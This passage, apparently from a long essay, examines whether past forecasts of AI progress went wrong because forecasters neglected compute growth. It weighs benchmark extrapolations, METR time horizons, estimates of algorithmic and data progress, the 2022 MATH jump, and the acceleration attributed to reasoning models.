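| ARC (school science) | 51.5% | 96.3% | Better |
| HellaSwag (everyday events) | 79.3% | 95.3% | As expected |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 77.7% | 87.5% | Worse |
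| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 36.5% | 80.9% | Worse |

The average of the four was again right on the trend, and again he had expected newer methods to push it higher.

This is probably the best evidence that the right compute figures would have led to roughly the right predictions of benchmark scores. But by 2023 the line had been revised to include PaLM's scores and a formula from 2022, neither of which a forecaster could have used in 2020. GPT-4 also scored above 95% on two of the four benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, with less than 70 times GPT-3's compute. The original post had estimated that near-perfect scores would take at least 1,000 times, though that estimate covered all the categories, some of them harder. A forecaster who relied on it would have been too cautious about ARC and HellaSwag even with the right compute figures.

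Averages also hide how badly the method can do on a single task. On arithmetic and unscrambling words, scores barely rose across the smaller GPT-3 models and then shot up. On ANLI, a set of questions people wrote to fool language models, only the largest model was beginning to improve, and Finnveden didn't try to extrapolate those scores. He suspected that scores jumped suddenly because the tasks were narrow and became easy once a model had learned the trick. That seems plausible, but many of the milestones people forecast are narrow too.

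### Tests on newer models

Zhang, Jin and colleagues ran a much larger test in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026). They collected scores for thousands of open models that developers had tuned after the main training run. For each amount of compute, they estimated a threshold score that only the best 2% of models should exceed. They fitted an S-curve to these thresholds using models from one period, then checked the curve against models from the next.

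The share of new models that fell below the boundary differed from the intended 98% by 2.2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 points for a rule that used the same cut-off for every model regardless of compute. By another standard measure of error, adding compute improved the predictions by about a fifth. Both improvements are perhaps smaller than one would guess from reading about scaling laws.

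On four of the six benchmarks, including tests of graduate-level science and professional knowledge, the scores models could reach with a given amount of compute hardly changed over time, but on hard competition mathematics they kept rising. Forecasters had made one of their biggest mistakes on competition mathematics in 2022. If scores were already rising this way then, compute figures alone wouldn't have fixed that mistake.

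Zhang and colleagues' test was easier than real forecasting in one important way. The periods were mostly three months apart, and the test covered only amounts of compute found in both periods, whereas a forecaster in 2020 had to predict how models far larger than any that existed would perform.

Training compute is also a poor predictor of how leading models released at about the same time rank in capability. Ho and colleagues combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. Grok 4, which had the largest known training run, scored 2.51, the same as OpenAI's o3 and below GPT-5's 2.65. Grok 4 used 24 times as much compute as GPT-4 and scored well above GPT-4's 1.60, but other companies got similar improvements with smaller runs.

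### From compute to the length of tasks

Unlike benchmark scores, METR's time horizon has no maximum, which makes it more convenient for long-range forecasts. It measures the length of software task a model can complete. At METR's usual success rate of 50%, GPT-4's time horizon was 4 minutes, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026).

Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker connected this measure to compute in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They assumed only that time horizon depends in some way on effective compute, which gives:

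> growth in time horizon = ε × (growth in training compute + growth in algorithmic efficiency)

Growth rates are logarithmic, and ε measures how much time horizon grows for a given increase in effective compute. In the model, algorithms improve in proportion to growth in experimental compute. If developers keep spending the same share of their compute on experiments, growth in effective compute is proportional to growth in total compute. Time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so ε must have stayed constant. Halving the growth rate of compute would therefore halve the growth rate of time horizon.

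Whitfill and colleagues checked the relationship between compute and time horizon in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families of open models. Each developer trained its family's models in several sizes with the same methods, so differences within a family mostly come from compute. Across 30 data points, a single slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups, and 95% after adjusting for models with an inefficient balance of size and data. The estimated ε was 0.454, meaning that doubling effective compute increases the length of tasks a model can complete by about 37%. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider this decisive, because they had only two families, they inferred most of the time horizons from benchmark scores, and the largest models did slightly worse than a straight line would predict.

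Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms improved 3.5-fold a year. Their numbers let us predict Grok 4 in hindsight from GPT-4, which came out about 2.3 years earlier.

| Assumption | Predicted time horizon of Grok 4 |
|---|---|
| True compute, algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year | 64 minutes |
| Compute follows Moore's law, algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year | 22 minutes |
| Compute follows Moore's law and algorithms slow down in proportion | 8 minutes |

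Ho and colleagues fitted a formula to convert their capability scores into time horizons, and it gives 108 minutes for Grok 4. The forecast that uses the true compute comes closest but is still too low. The last row shows that if better algorithms depend on compute for experiments, a forecaster who neglects compute gets an answer 13 times too low.

But this estimate is very uncertain. The 95% interval for algorithmic progress runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold a year, which puts the first row anywhere from 34 minutes to almost 13 hours. The calculation is also partly circular. Whitfill and colleagues got the 3.5-fold figure by finding the rate of progress that made their equation match METR's measurements, so the equation's result was bound to be roughly right.

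Public data are unlikely to yield a better estimate. Of the 62 systems Costa audited, only seven had both a published estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. None of the open models had a time horizon.

The measure has also changed. METR replaced its task set with a newer version, and Costa compared seven models that had results on both. Each doubling on the old scale corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* reanalyses METR's data and finds that a different statistical model predicts task success better than METR's own and produces different time horizons. An apparent change in the returns to compute could therefore reflect only a change in measurement.

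### Forecasts that used only the date

Forecasters can often do just as well without compute figures. METR fitted a line to the logarithm of time horizon using only each model's release date, and the line explained 98% of the variation, according to *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), which disputes METR's conclusion that the growth is exponential. Ho and colleagues calculated models' scores without using dates or compute, and still found that the best models improved by a steady 0.55 points a year on their scale. Even in Go, Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in program strength in 2011 and predicted that programs would overtake the best humans in four years, which was off by one year.

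Compute could still have been important. When compute grows at a steady rate, its logarithm rises linearly with time, so a forecast based on dates implicitly includes that growth. No statistical method can separate the effect of compute from that of time using frontier trends alone, so Whitfill and colleagues had to look within families of models.

In early 2017, Brundage extended a trend in how well AI systems played Atari games and gave an 80% chance that the best median score would be between 300% and 500% of a human tester's by the end of the year. The best result was 434%. But in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018), he noted that the winning system, Ape-X, had used far more computing power than earlier ones. The best system he knew of with resources like those of 2016 reached only 223%, so a forecast that assumed a fixed compute budget would have been about half the actual score. Brundage's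 forecast came true because researchers kept getting more compute, although he hadn't forecast that growth.

A forecaster in 2021 or 2022 could have ignored compute and still done well by extending the right trend in benchmark scores, but new benchmarks such as MATH had hardly any trend to extend.

Compute figures become more useful for forecasting when compute growth is about to change. Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending projections, reported by The Information in 2025, which imply that the company's compute will keep growing at about its past rate until 2028 and then grow more slowly. If the past trend in time horizon continues, AI will complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2029, whereas their model predicts 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years, because models reach that milestone later and more of the progress has to happen after the slowdown begins.

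The length of the delays depends on whether the returns to compute diminish. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed them to, the delay for week-long tasks grew from two years to seven. There were hints of diminishing returns in the largest Llama and Qwen models. Adding human researchers to the model made less difference. With them included, halving compute growth cut time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Whitfill and colleagues also assumed that AI systems will not improve algorithms quickly without more compute. If AI systems do improve algorithms this way, the delays would be much shorter.

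OpenAI expected its spending on compute to triple in 2026, so the slowdown hasn't arrived. Until it does, the two methods will give nearly the same forecasts, so good results from either won't show which is right.

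## Evidence that other errors mattered more

A forecaster with the right compute figures would still have misjudged some milestones, such as competition mathematics. If forecasters' mistakes about methods or the returns to compute were usually bigger than their mistake about spending, then neglecting compute growth was a real but secondary error.

### How fast methods improved

The standard estimate of algorithmic progress comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 with known scores for predicting the text of Wikipedia articles or of an older standard collection. They then took Hoffmann's formula for a model's error and let its inputs become more effective every year:

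> error = A ÷ (N × e^(a·t))^α + B ÷ (D × e^(b·t))^β

As before, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and t is the year. The rates a and b are how fast each parameter and each token become more effective as methods improve. If a 2020 model makes smaller errors than a 2014 model of the same size trained on the same amount of text, the difference counts as progress in methods. Compute is proportional to N × D, so a + b is the yearly growth in efficiency. In the best fit, the compute needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months, which is a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency per year. The 95% interval for the yearly gain is 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold.

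Between 2014 and 2023, better methods produced a roughly 22,000-fold gain in efficiency, while training compute grew about a million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, compute contributed 58% of the total. Ho and colleagues also calculated Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every possible order of adding the factors, so there is no need to choose which to correct first. Better methods accounted for 41% of the improvement from a 2012 language model to its 2016 successor. From a 2018 model to GPT-3, they accounted for only 7%, and scaling accounted for the rest.

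*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It estimated that compute accounted for 77% of the top model's score early in that period and 88% at the end. But it uses Llama 2 70B as the early top model, when GPT-4 was already out and much better. Its frontier therefore starts too low, which helps explain why it finds that compute at the frontier grew nearly 5,000-fold in about two years.

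These studies measure the causes of progress, not the causes of forecasting errors. If forecasters had expected all of the growth in compute, it could account for 90% of progress and none of the error. A factor's contribution to the error depends on the gap between its expected and actual growth, and the actual rate of algorithmic progress is very uncertain.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four estimates and got an efficiency gain of 2.5-fold a year, though he gave most weight to the compute needed to run models rather than train them. Mertens and colleagues found that methods shared by all developers made compute 7.5 times as effective between the first and last parts of their period, or roughly 3.4-fold a year. In Epoch AI's 2026 newsletter post *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho guessed tenfold a year, with an 80% interval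 from 2-fold to 50-fold. His guess includes post-training, the further training after a model has learned to predict text. Ho also conceded that the 2024 method treats all laboratories as equally skilled at any given time, which could make its estimate as much as nine times too fast.

A forecaster might expect compute to double every two years and algorithms to improve 1.3-fold a year, when compute actually grows fivefold. The table shows how much of the resulting error in effective compute, on a logarithmic scale, comes from algorithms.

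| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Growth per year | Algorithms' share of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 2.5-fold | 34% |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.7-fold | 37% |
| Mertens and colleagues | 3.4-fold | 43% |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 62% |

Even for a forecaster who anchored on Moore's law, the larger error could have been about either compute or algorithms. Cotra's larger error was clearly about algorithms, since she had compute about right until 2025.

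### Gains that appear only at scale

A 22,000-fold gain in efficiency is hard to reconcile with how little language models seem to have changed. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of this gain by training small models with and without the period's main improvements. Together, the improvements they tested, including the switch to the Transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models), made training only 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM, the type of network that came before. Even after adding other researchers' estimates for changes they hadn't tested, the total was under 100-fold.

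They then trained both types of network at several sizes, and the gap widened as the models improved. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023 gave a total gain of 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer and Hoffmann's better balance between model size and data accounted for 88% of that gain, and both changes help more in larger runs.

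Suppose nobody had any new ideas after the Transformer and developers simply trained bigger ones. Measured against an LSTM, efficiency would still seem to improve every year. Gundlach and colleagues put this apparent progress at about 63% a year when compute grows 4.1-fold a year, which implies:

> gain over an LSTM ∝ (training compute)^0.35

If compute had doubled only every two years, the same formula would give 13% a year. A forecaster who neglects growth in compute will therefore underestimate measured algorithmic progress too, even without misjudging researchers' ingenuity. Compute also affects algorithmic progress because researchers need it to run experiments.

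The result is suggestive, but the largest model tested had only 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that the extrapolation covers at least five orders of magnitude. The result also explains less about forecasts made after 2020, because the Transformer was already in general use by then. Gundlach and colleagues note that if one compares recent models with an ordinary Transformer instead of an LSTM, the main later change to the architecture gives a constant twofold gain and the yearly growth disappears.

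Models still improved after 2020 for a given amount of training compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, does far better on MMLU than GPT-3 but used about as much training compute, so larger training runs can't directly explain the gain. Epoch AI estimates from this comparison that efficiency improved two- to fivefold a year.

Better training data may have mattered more than better model designs. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public collections of training text from the same years, and trained small models on the combinations. Switching from the oldest text to the newest helped as much as a 12-fold increase in compute, while switching from the oldest design to the newest helped only as much as a 3.7-fold increase. Together the gains were equivalent to a 1.57-fold increase in compute each year, well below most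 other estimates. Patel and Han think work on model design helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, which their small runs couldn't show. They also suspect that careful selection of text matters less for large models.

Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) had already argued that better data accounted for most algorithmic progress. Some of that data takes compute to produce. In distillation, developers train a small model on the output of a large one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original BERT's capabilities with 3% of the training compute, but could only be trained once BERT existed. Estimates of algorithmic progress usually count only the small model's compute, so part of the apparent gain comes from an earlier, larger training run.

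*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* tries to estimate how much each kind of improvement contributed in one case. Nanochat, a small model, matches GPT-2 from seven years earlier at about one six-hundredth of the cost. The post attributes 6-fold of that reduction to cheaper hardware, 8-fold to better data, 5-fold to better learning algorithms and 2.5-fold to tuning the software to the hardware. These are rough guesses chosen to fit the total, but on any similar split, a forecaster who counted only cheaper hardware would have missed most of the improvement at a fixed, tiny budget.

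### The 2022 jump on MATH

Compute explains very little of the error in Steinhardt's contest, where forecasters expected AI to score 12.7% on MATH by June 2022 and it scored 50.3%.

The largest published language models had grown, but not especially fast. PaLM, from April 2022, took eight times as much training compute as GPT-3 had taken almost two years earlier. A forecaster who assumed that compute doubled every two years would have expected about twice as much as GPT-3, and one who extended the trend of fivefold annual growth would have expected about 20 times as much.

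Google's researchers then made Minerva by training PaLM further on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics (*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, 2022). For the largest version, this took only about 3% more compute. They also had the model write many solutions to each problem (64 for the largest version) and submit the most common answer. The compute figures below are based on six operations per parameter per token.

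| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | MATH score, one solution | MATH score, most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 8.8% | – |
| Minerva, 8 billion | 5 × 10²² | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| Minerva, 62 billion | 3.3 × 10²³ | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| Minerva, 540 billion | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 33.6% | 50.3% |

The previous best score was 6.9%. PaLM raised it by 1.9 percentage points, training on mathematics by another 24.8, and choosing the most common answer by another 16.7.

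Taking the steps in the other order raises compute's share of the jump from 4% to 16%. The middle-sized Minerva was trained with about as much compute as GPT-3 and scored 43.4%. With the new data and the voting, but no growth in compute since 2020, AI would therefore still have beaten the forecast by 30 points. The extra compute then adds the last 6.9 points.

The largest Minerva scored twice as high as the smallest, so scale did matter once the model had suitable data. Sampling 64 solutions also uses compute, though when the model answers rather than during training. But neglect of growth in training compute still does not explain the underestimate on this benchmark, because the smallest Minerva scored twice the forecast with only a sixth of GPT-3's training compute.

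The contest's other big miss looks similar. Forecasters expected 57.1% on MMLU, but Chinchilla reached 67.5% by better balancing model size and training data. It used about twice GPT-3's compute, almost exactly the increase Moore's law would have allowed by then. A forecaster who expected compute to follow Moore's law could have been right about compute and still missed both results.

But the contest covers only one year, in which compute was unusually flat. In a separate analysis of the hardest MATH problems, Mertens and colleagues found that compute accounted for about three-quarters of the top models' performance between 2022 and 2025. This was true even though shared methods improved faster on those problems than on general knowledge (11-fold compared with 7.5-fold).

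### People who expected little from more compute

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues considered scale when they released the MATH benchmark in March 2021. They calculated that if the trend among existing models continued, a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to score 40%, compared with GPT-3's 1.75 × 10¹¹. No plausible budget would pay for such a model, so better spending forecasts would not have changed their minds.

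They were also roughly right about the effect of scale alone, as PaLM's 8.8% shows. They had said that progress would need better algorithms, and Minerva's training data and voting provided such improvements 15 months later. Anyone who relied on their calculation made the mistake of assuming that these improvements would take a long time.

Others doubted that more compute would help at all. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in January 2022 that no text explains what happens to an object on a table when somebody pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. Language models were answering such questions correctly by the following year. LeCun worked for a company with enormous computing resources and had imagined a model far beyond any that existed, so he probably hadn't neglected compute.

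In March 2022, five months before OpenAI finished training GPT-4, the psychologist Gary Marcus published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. He discussed the scaling laws and argued that, like Moore's law, they were only observations that might stop holding. He also thought they measured the wrong thing, because predicting words is not the same as understanding them.

Doubts about scaling remained common even when the investment was plain to see. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. News outlets had run headlines in late 2024 that scaling was dead, and many people found GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, disappointing. According to Transformer, scepticism was growing inside AI companies too.

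The AAAI result is weaker evidence of a forecasting error than the earlier statements are. It concerns general intelligence, which nobody has built, so the 76% may be right. Some of those respondents may also have expected rapid progress from approaches other than current ones. But the result shows that people can know about huge budgets and still expect them to fall short.

One reply is that sceptics never really imagined such scale. Someone who says "any amount of compute" may be picturing a model only slightly bigger than those they have used. This is plausible for the many academics who had never worked on a large training run. Gundlach and colleagues give a reason why small experiments could also mislead them: a method whose benefits grow with scale may look unimpressive until someone tries it in a large run.

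The reply doesn't fit LeCun or Hendrycks well, since both considered extremely large models. Nor does it fit the 2018 conference survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, in which almost half of respondents thought even unlimited computing would less than double the speed of progress. It also changes the explanation, because someone who knows how large the next model will be but can't picture what it will do has misjudged the returns to compute rather than the amount of spending.

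### Faster progress on a steady compute trend

A few months after the first headlines about the end of scaling, AI was improving faster than before. Among models without reasoning training, the best score on Epoch AI's capability index rose 6 points a year, from GPT-4's 126 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5's 138 almost two years later. Since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the best score has risen 14 points a year, from 137 to 162 in June 2026.

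Training compute kept growing about fivefold a year, the trend Epoch AI had reported, with no jump to match the index's. If each point on the index had still required as much growth in compute as before, compute would have had to grow about 43-fold a year to produce 14 points.

Some comparisons hold the base model fixed. The Chinese company DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, which is V3 with reasoning training added, less than a month later. V3 scores 133 on the index and R1 scores 140, so reasoning training added seven points, more than the old trend added in a year. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same base model, GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored 129 in May 2024, and GPT-5 scored 150 fifteen months later.

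The speed-up is real but may not be general. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each predicted later results. On three measures, a separate, steeper line for reasoning models described the data best. All three consist largely of programming and mathematics, where training by trial and error is easier because a computer can check the answers. The fourth, a set of machine-learning problems that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only a year of data from before reasoning models.

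The timing is also a little uncertain. An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, dated the acceleration on the index to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out.

This matters for forecasts made around 2024, but it can't explain why forecasts made in 2021 and 2022 had already failed by 2023. Someone around 2024 who knew the exact compute path and extended the old 6-point trend would have been 16 points too low after two years, which is more than the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. Benjamin Todd made a milder version of this mistake by forecasting something between the old and new trends.

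A defender of the account can answer that reasoning models also require a lot of compute and money. Developers train them with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. SemiAnalysis attributes the recent gains to developers using more and more compute for this training. Epoch AI notes that companies publish too little about this compute for anyone to measure how it has grown, so the steady fivefold trend may leave out some of the compute that mattered most. Reasoning models also use more compute for each answer. Epoch AI says that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning.

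This is a good reason to forecast a company's whole budget and not just its largest training run. But if everything that money pays for counts as compute, no evidence could contradict the claim that forecasters went wrong by neglecting compute. A forecaster in 2022 who knew that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026 would still have had to guess that reinforcement learning would work so well on language models. Scale was probably necessary, since Epoch AI thinks reasoning training would have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2. But GPT-4 was already large enough, and o1-preview didn't come out until 18 months later.

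The share of progress attributed to better methods depends on whether the compute used to develop them is counted as a cause. Tadepalli cites an estimate from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that better algorithms produced 46% of the growth in the length of tasks AI can complete. But the paper's model assumes that algorithmic progress depends entirely on compute for experiments, so compute accounts for 54% of the growth if only its direct effect is counted, and all of it if its effect on algorithms is included. Choosing between those figures requires knowing what researchers would have discovered if budgets had stayed small, and no leading laboratory has kept its budget small since 2020.
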